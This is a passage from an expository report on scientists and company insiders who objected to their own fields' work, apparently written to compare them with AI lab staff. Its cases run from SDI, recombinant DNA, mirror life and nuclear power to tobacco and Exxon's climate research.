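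The Eastport Study Group gave the official response that December in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, which recommended a research programme on battle management. The group thought the software was feasible if designers divided the defence into loosely connected parts, so that an error in one would not bring down the rest. This would help with isolated faults, but stations running the same program would share the same errors, and there would still be no way to test the whole defence under attack.

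In 1985, Parnas warned a congressional committee of catastrophic failure (Gordon, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, 1985). He had expected to lose his military contracts. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said he was surprised to have kept them, though by then he no longer wanted any from the United States. He added that scientists who knew Reagan's missile shield was unrealistic had told him the programme was good for their laboratories anyway.

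### Physicists who refused the money

Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1985. Their pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", and signatories promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that 57% of faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, John Kogut, one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 signatories, including 21 Nobel laureates.

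Most of these people had never worked on missile defence and refused to start, as a few physicists had refused to join the bomb project in the 1940s. Lise Meitner, who helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to work on the bomb, and so did Fermi's old collaborator Franco Rasetti. People who refuse at the outset are not insiders in this report's sense. They may understand the science well, but they have not seen the secret work and have no job in it to lose.

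James Ionson, the SDI programme's chief scientist, similarly said that the vast majority of signatories worked in irrelevant fields. His division received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could afford about a tenth of them, so other scientists were asking for the money that signatories refused. Still, some signatories gave up a chance of funding by joining the boycott. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* notes that a senior Pentagon official wanted at the time to withhold research money from outspoken critics.

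Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina expressed deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution in pressuring colleagues over what they chose to study.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's members, because a petition shows only the views of those who sign it. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. But 77% supported basic laboratory research on missile defence. Like the Chicago scientists in 1945, most physicists objected to a particular use of their field but were willing to let some of the work continue.

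Staff at government and industrial laboratories signed a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. It did not ask anyone to refuse funding, because laboratory staff seldom chose who funded them and refusing could have meant resigning. More than 1,600 people signed at first, many of them working on SDI research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. Daniel Fisher later reported 2,100 signatures from 81 laboratories. These signatories resemble AI lab staff more closely than the professors do, though some of them had never worked on SDI either.

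Nobody can turn that number into a reliable dissent rate. The Manhattan Project kept central personnel records, but SDI spread its money over contracts with companies, universities and laboratories, and many people worked on it only part of the time. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* notes that SDI employed scientists and engineers but few production workers. Its workforce therefore resembled an AI lab's much more than the Manhattan Project's did, but counting its scientists would still involve a good deal of guesswork.

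Very few people are known to have left work on SDI in protest. Besides Parnas, the most prominent person to leave was Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the X-ray laser that helped inspire the programme. The Scientist's *So They Say* reports that he resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, sold his house, told the laboratory he had flu and went into hiding. He did not lead a campaign against the programme.

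Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, believed that Teller had given White House officials a wildly optimistic account of the X-ray laser, and he wrote letters to correct it. The laboratory's director would not let him send them. Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985, four months after Parnas left the panel, but the public did not learn why until 1987.

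## Biologists who called for limits on their own research

In July 1974, 11 American biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments, and the colleagues did so for about seven months. They had two advantages over the Chicago scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945. The biologists' work was not secret, and several of them ran the laboratories that would have to stop.

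Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. A bacterium that takes up this DNA can copy it each time it divides, and may use the new genes as it uses its own.

### How the alarm began

Around 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals. Robert Pollack, who worked at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory in New York State, heard about the project and objected. *E. coli*, the bacterium that most molecular biologists use, also lives in the human gut. If Berg's molecules got into *E. coli*, laboratory staff might swallow bacteria that carried tumour genes.

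The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg had never planned to put the molecules into bacteria, whereas Time's *DOOMSDAY* says he gave up exactly that experiment. Either way, he held off because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many of the people taking up this work were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and skip the precautions that microbiologists took. In January 1973 he organised a meeting on laboratory safety at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

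By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had built a plasmid containing a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Plasmids are small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. The team put theirs into *E. coli*, and the gene worked. Several scientists who heard about such results at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy's president asked Berg for help. Meanwhile other researchers were writing to ask for plasmids. Berg told Time he was "really shocked" that some of them wanted to do the tumour virus experiment he had abandoned.

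### The Berg letter

Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 and published its appeal that July. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also wanted researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

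It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. And it called for scientists from around the world to meet early the next year to decide what to do.

The signatories were Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Watson had already won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering the structure of DNA, and Berg, Baltimore and Nathans later won Nobel Prizes too. The letter cited work by four of the 11 signatories, Boyer, Cohen, Davis and Hogness, among its causes for concern. The signatories conceded that their worry rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile science.

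Berg and the National Library of Medicine both report that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. The library calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. A few physicists, including Leo Szilard, had set a partial precedent in 1939 by asking colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission, but they wanted secrecy and continued the experiments.

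### Asilomar and the 1976 rules

About 150 scientists came to the second Asilomar conference in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had hardly any data on the risks. Most voted to end the moratorium and resume work under strict rules, with stronger containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. They thought a few kinds of experiment were too dangerous to do with the containment then available.

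People often describe Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves, but the historian Luis Campos, whom Ornes (2026) interviewed for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, calls it "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. By his account, the participants started drafting rules only after lawyers brought up liability for laboratory leaks.

The NIH turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976. These assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, EK1 to EK3.

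| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A K-12 strain altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
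| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals |

Biological containment was the cleverer half of the scheme, because it did not depend on anyone following a procedure. A spill of 10 billion EK2 bacteria, roughly what a few millilitres of dense culture contain, should have left about

10,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 100

survivors, even if every airlock failed.

The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Congress considered several bills and passed none, but in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT for some months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

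### Chargaff, Sinsheimer and Watson

Some eminent biologists thought the rules were far too weak. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, had discovered regularities in the composition of DNA that helped Watson and Francis Crick work out its structure. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he objected to using *E. coli* at all, because it lives in people, and argued that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. He doubted that scientists had the right to take an irreversible step to satisfy their curiosity.

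Robert Sinsheimer, who led biology at the California Institute of Technology, suspected that a natural barrier kept the genes of bacteria and higher organisms apart, and that mixing them might affect evolution in ways nobody could foresee. The NIH rules dealt with immediate dangers to health but not with this risk. He wanted scientists to confine the work to a few high-security laboratories.

By the time of the conference, Watson, by contrast, wanted to lift the moratorium he had asked for seven months earlier. He later called the alarm a mistake and regretted signing the letter. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, also opposed the rules at Asilomar, partly because he feared that temporary guidelines would become fixed regulations.

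Watson was right about the risk. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments in 30 years, with no documented hazard to public health. Sinsheimer's fear also faded as biologists found that genes move between species in nature. Scientists did the earliest experiments under containment, so their good record could partly reflect the precautions, but the record stayed good after the NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s.

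Berg accepted that those who had seen no risk were right, but still thought the letter was worth writing. He believed that by raising the problem themselves, before a reporter or a disaffected colleague could, the scientists won enough public trust to avoid restrictive national laws. There is no way to test that belief. The case does show that alarm among insiders is not proof of danger, because these scientists knew as much about the technology as anyone alive and still overestimated the risk.

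### Mirror life

The next large group of biologists to ask for a halt was much more frightened. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* on 12 December 2024 against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses.

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It would work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but other organisms' molecules would not fit its molecules properly.

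In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain why this could be lethal. Bacteria regularly get into the body through tiny gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Immune cells recognise an invader partly by the handedness of its molecules. They then chop up its proteins and display the fragments to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being chopped up and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked inside people, other animals and plants.

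Timothy Hand, an immunologist and one of the 38, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he saw how many steps before antibody production depend on chirality.

Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Its main handicap would be a lack of food, since it could not use many natural nutrients. But *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and so could its mirror version. Biologists might also engineer it to eat ordinary sugar. The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

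Critics of the warning point out that most of this is extrapolation. Some sugars that coat cells already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise either. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, ranked them about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the 38, replies that nobody has seriously weakened the central argument, and that the remaining uncertainty is over which mirror bacterium would be worst. Researchers can test individual immune reactions with harmless mirror molecules, but they would have to make a whole mirror organism to observe how it spreads.

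### The people who stopped

The 38 included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and well-known synthetic biologists such as George Church and Craig Venter. Some of the others had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, describe starting work on one in about 2018. Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, then shared a grant from the US National Science Foundation to develop the technology. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, puts the grant at $4 million, while McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, put it at $3 million. McCarty and Moorhouse also name Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, among the authors who had once hoped to help create mirror life.

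John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, attended a workshop in 2019 that recommended mirror bacteria to the foundation as an exciting project. He recalls that everyone there thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist attended. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly raised the danger in 1992, but few people took it seriously while the technology was far off.

Esvelt, who was outside the group building the cells, revived the worry. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, began paying him in 2019 to study biological risks, including this one. In February 2022 he explained his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman was troubled and asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, but none of them could. From late 2023 a larger group tried to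 disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Adamala became convinced of the danger during that work and said she was embarrassed not to have noticed it first. Glass told Ornes that he "started feeling ill" as he realised where 20 years of his own research might lead.

Like Pollack in Berg's story, Esvelt was a scientist from a neighbouring field who noticed the danger, and in both cases the people doing the work were persuaded by argument. A sceptic might wonder whether Open Philanthropy's money shaped the conclusion, especially as it also funds the nonprofit that now campaigns on the issue. But funding for somebody else's research does not easily explain why Adamala and Glass gave up a project they had been excited about.

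Adamala and 37 colleagues asked for more than Berg's committee had. The committee's 1974 letter sought a pause while scientists assessed the risk. Adamala's group argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they were safe. The group also opposed making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but did not want to restrict research on smaller mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

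The public hardly noticed the warning. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when "it didn't stop the world". Newspapers covered it, but the 38 scientists attracted far less attention with a 299-page technical report than Jacob Coxon did with a few posts about AI.

### What happened by the end of 2026

Institutions responded more readily. At a conference in February 2025 to mark 50 years since Asilomar, biologists signed an appeal against creating mirror life, and by April 96 experts from more than 20 countries had supported it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In a brief published on 9 March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place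 well before mirror life becomes possible.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, went furthest. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. According to another footnote, stopping privately funded research would take further legislation.

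According to Ireland, researchers had by then scaled back or abandoned the earlier mirror-cell projects, and the scientists who wrote the warning did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. But no binding worldwide ban exists. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by co-hosts of an international meeting in Singapore that September, reports that scientists still disagree about where research should stop.

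Much of that argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala wants research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because making a mirror cell would then be fairly easy. Zhu wants to build one because it could produce mirror drugs more cheaply than chemical synthesis can.

Work on ordinary synthetic cells also continues, and it makes mirror life easier to create. On 1 July 2026, Adamala's own team announced a cell assembled from chemicals that could feed, grow and reproduce, Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in the New York Times. The cell has normal chirality, and the 2024 warning had explicitly said that most such research should continue. But the 38 scientists had estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away, and progress like her team's could shorten that time.

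### Why biologists could hold back

In both cases the critics largely controlled the work they criticised. Berg could cancel his experiment, and Adamala could redirect her laboratory's research. They needed nobody's permission and did not have to resign before speaking. The National Academy of Sciences also backed Berg's committee. An engineer at a company can refuse to work on a project, but the company will usually give it to somebody else.

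The fields were also small. Adamala and Glass say that very few laboratories were interested in mirror life, so one group of colleagues could talk to most of the relevant researchers. Nearly all of them depended on public agencies or charities, which had no product to launch and could make scientists' requests a condition of funding.

Little money was at stake when the Berg letter appeared, but this changed quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell drugs made with recombinant DNA. The next year, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone an insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet approved. They later destroyed the results and started again. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work on more recent disputes, partly because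 economic self-interest often complicates them. AI lab staff made a similar request in "Pacing the Frontier", but they addressed it to a government because they could not slow their employers down themselves.

Small numbers, public funding and secure jobs did not always lead biologists to agree on limits. In 2014 they split over experiments that make dangerous viruses, such as bird flu, more transmissible between mammals. One group wanted to curtail the experiments until someone had properly assessed the risks, while another insisted that the work was necessary and that laboratories could do it safely. Hundreds of scientists signed one group's statement or the other's. That October the US government paused funding for some of the work until the end of 2017.

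Supporters of the virus experiments thought the work was essential for spotting the next pandemic, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror life could point to other ways of getting almost every benefit they would lose by stopping. The argument about viruses continues. In August 2026, Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* reported that infectious disease experts feared the new American policy would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

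## Company insiders in nuclear power, tobacco and oil

Unlike the biologists Paul Berg and Kate Adamala, engineers at a reactor manufacturer or chemists at a cigarette company can rarely call off work that worries them. They can complain to a manager, go outside the company or keep quiet.

### The usual whistleblower

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew 30 names at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they read interviews and press reports and recorded 58 facts about the person, the employer and the wrongdoing.

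The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated employee or executive with a good position in a large organisation. The median age was 44. Half the organisations had more than about 38,000 staff.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Reported an organisation with more than 10,000 staff | 57–73% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
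| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure treats every unclear case as a no, and the higher figure treats it as a yes.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This is roughly what Albert Hirschman would have expected of loyal employees. The high share of moral motives is more surprising, because whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, and found that many whistleblowers had mixed motives.

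The sample is strongly biased towards famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing something. Anonymous people seldom become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably higher than the sample's 13%. The sample is also small: only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share between about 4% and 31%. We also can't calculate a dissent rate from these cases, because the lists leave out employees who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing.

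### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman was a chemist and physician who had produced plutonium for the Manhattan Project. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, wanted him to set up a division at the Livermore weapons laboratory to study the health effects of radiation. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman* (1995), he recalled that the laboratory's director offered him a written guarantee that he could return full-time to his professorship at Berkeley if he was ever unhappy at Livermore.

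Gofman warned the commissioners that he would not keep quiet about anything the public ought to know. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had supervised his doctorate, replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth." Three months later, by Gofman's account, an AEC official asked him and five other scientists to talk a colleague, Harold Knapp, out of publishing. Knapp had calculated that some people in Utah had received a hundred times more radiation from fallout than the AEC had said was possible. The six found his work sound and told him to publish it.

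The open dispute began in 1969. Federal guidelines then allowed peaceful uses of atomic energy to expose the population to an average of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. At an engineering conference that October, Gofman and his Livermore colleague Arthur Tamplin estimated that this dose would cause at least 16,000 extra deaths a year if everyone in the United States received it. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth, according to Garrison-Morton's *Low dose radiation and cancer*, a bibliographic entry on their paper.

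Their argument depended on what radiation scientists call the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose carries some risk and the risk rises in proportion to the dose. With about 200 million Americans, the calculation is

200,000,000 × 0.17 = 34,000,000 person-rads a year

34,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 2,100 person-rads for each death

Under this model, cutting the dose tenfold would also cut the deaths tenfold, to 1,600. If small doses do no harm, the estimate is wrong. Nobody could settle the question by observation, because a few thousand extra cancer deaths would be undetectable among the hundreds of thousands in the United States every year.

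The AEC rejected the claim that its standards were inadequate, according to the abstract of its *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970). It also pointed out that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less radiation than the limit allowed. That was reassuring about existing plants, but it also meant a lower limit would have cost the industry little.

According to Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, Gofman's testimony to the Senate in early 1970 led the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the effects of radiation. In 1972 the committee estimated that the permitted dose would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had therefore probably overestimated the deaths, but they were right that the limit could be lowered.

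By then the argument had damaged Gofman's and Tamplin's careers. The Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks* reports that they lost virtually all their research funding and eventually their positions at Livermore. Gofman went back to Berkeley, as guaranteed, and Tamplin went to work for an environmental group.

### Three engineers leave General Electric

On 2 February 1976, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, resigned together and called in the press. Gregory Minor and Richard Hubbard were 38, and Dale Bridenbaugh was 44. The historian J. Samuel Walker notes in *Three Mile Island* (2004) that they had 54 years of service between them, families to support and no immediate job prospects.

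Minor had designed safety and control systems. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) told his manager that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and that his generation would use nuclear power for 30 years and leave the waste to thousands of generations. He also feared that uranium would run short and push the industry towards plutonium, which terrorists could use in weapons. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, all three engineers were upset by American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and by India's 1974 atomic bomb test.

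A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shaken Minor, who had worked on the plant's design. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks had set fire to electrical cables. The plant had backup systems, but their wires ran through the same tunnel as the main ones. The reactors shut down safely. Minor's son told Guernica the fire convinced his father that, however good the design, something could always go wrong, usually because of simple human error.

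Bridenbaugh's objection was more specific. He had led a review of the Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material if a pipe broke in one of General Electric's older reactors. In such an accident, steam would rush into a ring-shaped tank of water and condense. Bridenbaugh said the designers had not allowed for the sudden forces this would put on the tank and its supports. He wanted some plants to shut down until engineers had finished the analysis, but neither General Electric nor the utilities that owned the plants would agree.

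The three testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 18 February. The Michigan Daily's *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976), a news agency report, says Bridenbaugh told the committee that about 20 reactors used the containment system and that only one, in Vermont, had shut down because of it. He blamed a rush to get more plants running and did not accuse General Electric of negligence. Hubbard wanted the government to inspect older plants and keep new ones from starting up until all the safety problems were solved.

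Senator John Pastore, the chairman, was sceptical. He told them they had known from the start that radiation kills people, and asked whether a nuclear accident had ever caused a death. Bridenbaugh answered that they were concerned about technical flaws and what these might cause in future.

### How the industry answered

General Electric pointed out that the three were a small part of the hundreds of nuclear engineers it employed. If it had 500, for instance, the dissent rate was

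3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%

The company also denied that the engineers had ever raised a broad concern with management, but the engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation from the AEC in 1975, asked its independent advisory committee on reactor safety whether the engineers had raised anything new. The committee also considered complaints from Robert Pollard, an engineer who had just resigned from the NRC's staff. In the transcript of the NRC's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), a General Electric manager says critics had "not come up with a single new issue".

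His colleague Ron Engel then went through the technical complaints one by one, accepting that many of the faults were real but denying that they made the plants unsafe. He said the company had inspected the spargers, the pipes that distribute water inside the reactor, at 20 plants and found cracks at six. None had broken apart, he said, and a large break would show up as uneven power across the reactor. He said the company had also found cracks in part of the mechanism that moves the control rods, but had run test mechanisms for six times their expected life without a failure.

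The advisory committee agreed that most of the issues were familiar. *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976) listed six that were new to the committee. They included possible damage to the concrete base under the reactor, new evidence about how emergency cooling water spreads over the fuel, the need to update training simulators, and the lack of a standard layout for control rooms. The NRC's staff had already considered four of the six, including the simulators, and found no problem.

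Three years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the cooling water. Part of the reactor's core melted. A presidential commission blamed poor operator training and a confusing control room, among other things. The engineers had been right to press the regulator about human error, but the accident did not vindicate their complaints about General Electric's equipment, because the company had not built that reactor.

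Their connection with the Fukushima disaster of 2011 is weaker than people often suggest. The Japanese plant used Mark I containments, and Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* presents the accident as the problem that had driven Bridenbaugh to resign. But in an interview published by Today, Bridenbaugh said that as far as he knew, the plant's owners had fixed the flaws he identified. He attributed the disaster to the earthquake and tsunami, and to a containment less forgiving than some others.

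Some scientists suspected a political motive for the resignations in 1976. The three engineers all belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life. They had decided to leave the previous December and then, according to *Time*, planned the announcement with another member, James Burch, who was campaigning for a state referendum to restrict nuclear power. The engineers went to work full-time for the referendum, which voters rejected in June by two to one.

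Careful staging doesn't make an engineer's objections wrong. But three friends who have discussed a question for months are not independent witnesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same view separately.

The wider profession largely opposed them. In 1975 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent about 16,000 people a petition for a drastic reduction in new reactors, and about 2,300 signed. The American Nuclear Society, whose members worked in the field, responded with a statement in favour of nuclear and coal power that gathered more than 32,000 signatures. Walker also describes how Ian Forbes, who had helped write the Union's 1971 attack on emergency cooling systems, decided by 1974 that engineers had solved the problem and became a vocal supporter of nuclear power.

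### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

Cigarette companies had much more to hide. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain without straining the heart. He and his colleague Paul Mele first had to measure what nicotine did. They ran a tube into a vein of each rat and let the rat press a lever for a dose. If rats press more for a drug than for salt water, psychologists call the drug a reinforcer and treat this as a warning that people may abuse it. The rats pressed more for nicotine than for salt water,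 and did the same for acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke. The two together had a stronger effect than either alone.

A journal accepted DeNoble's paper on nicotine in 1983, but Philip Morris made him withdraw it. In April 1984 the company closed the laboratory, and DeNoble and his fellow researcher lost their jobs. DeNoble later testified that managers and lawyers had worried about how the results could affect lawsuits brought by smokers. When the two tried again to publish after leaving, the company threatened legal action.

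They had signed confidentiality agreements and said little in public for the next ten years. At the April 1994 hearing, Representative Henry Waxman persuaded the president of Philip Morris's American cigarette business to release them from the agreements, and they testified two weeks later. The company replied, correctly, that their rats had shown no physical withdrawal symptoms, but a drug can be addictive without causing obvious ones.

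By then the experiment's findings were familiar to scientists, since other researchers had published similar results and the US Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. DeNoble's testimony mattered because it showed what Philip Morris had known in 1983.

### Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand joined Brown & Williamson in 1989 as head of research and development, earning about $300,000 a year. He had spent his career in health care companies and hoped to develop a safer cigarette. He came to believe that the company had no intention of making one, and it fired him in March 1993.

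His severance package included health insurance, which he needed because one of his daughters was seriously ill. That autumn the company sued him, alleging that he had discussed the package with a former colleague. To keep the insurance, he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. He nevertheless began secretly helping the Food and Drug Administration, and in 1995 he recorded an interview for the CBS television programme *60 Minutes*.

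Wigand said that Brown & Williamson used ammonia compounds to increase the effect of nicotine, and that lawyers had removed damaging material from the minutes of a scientific meeting. He also said the company had kept putting coumarin, a flavouring that caused tumours in laboratory animals, in a pipe tobacco because removing it might hurt sales. He accused his former chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, of lying to Congress about addiction. The company denied wrongdoing.

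CBS held back the interview because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing Wigand to break his contract. In November 1995, despite a Kentucky court order not to disclose the company's secrets, he repeated his allegations under oath in Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. CBS broadcast the full interview the following February, after the Wall Street Journal had published his testimony.

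Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for theft, fraud and breach of contract, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life. The Wall Street Journal checked the dossier and found little support for many of its most serious claims. Wigand reported death threats. His marriage ended, and he took a school teaching job at about a tenth of his old salary. The company dropped its lawsuit as part of a 1997 settlement with state governments.

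Other insiders came forward in the mid-1990s. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had copied thousands of pages of the company's internal papers, including Yeaman's note. Three former Philip Morris employees, including William Farone, a former research director, gave statements to the Food and Drug Administration. The industry had employed scientists to study smoke since the 1950s, but only a handful became known as critics. R.J. Reynolds closed a biology laboratory in 1970 and dismissed about two dozen staff. The public heard almost nothing from them until lawyers questioned some of them more than 20 years later.

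### Exxon's climate scientists

Exxon's scientists are a harder case, because they published much of what they knew. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist, told the company's top managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the climate. The next year he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2°C to 3°C. From 1979 Exxon used one of its oil tankers to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, and its researchers later built climate models with academic colleagues. A graph in a 1982 internal briefing showed carbon dioxide reaching about 415 parts per million in 2019, when the measured average was about 411.

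In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and in papers by its scientists from 1977 to 2003, and compared each one with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

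The three researchers also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that is no more accurate than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model predicted 0.15°C, the model is wrong by a quarter of the actual warming and scores 75%. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

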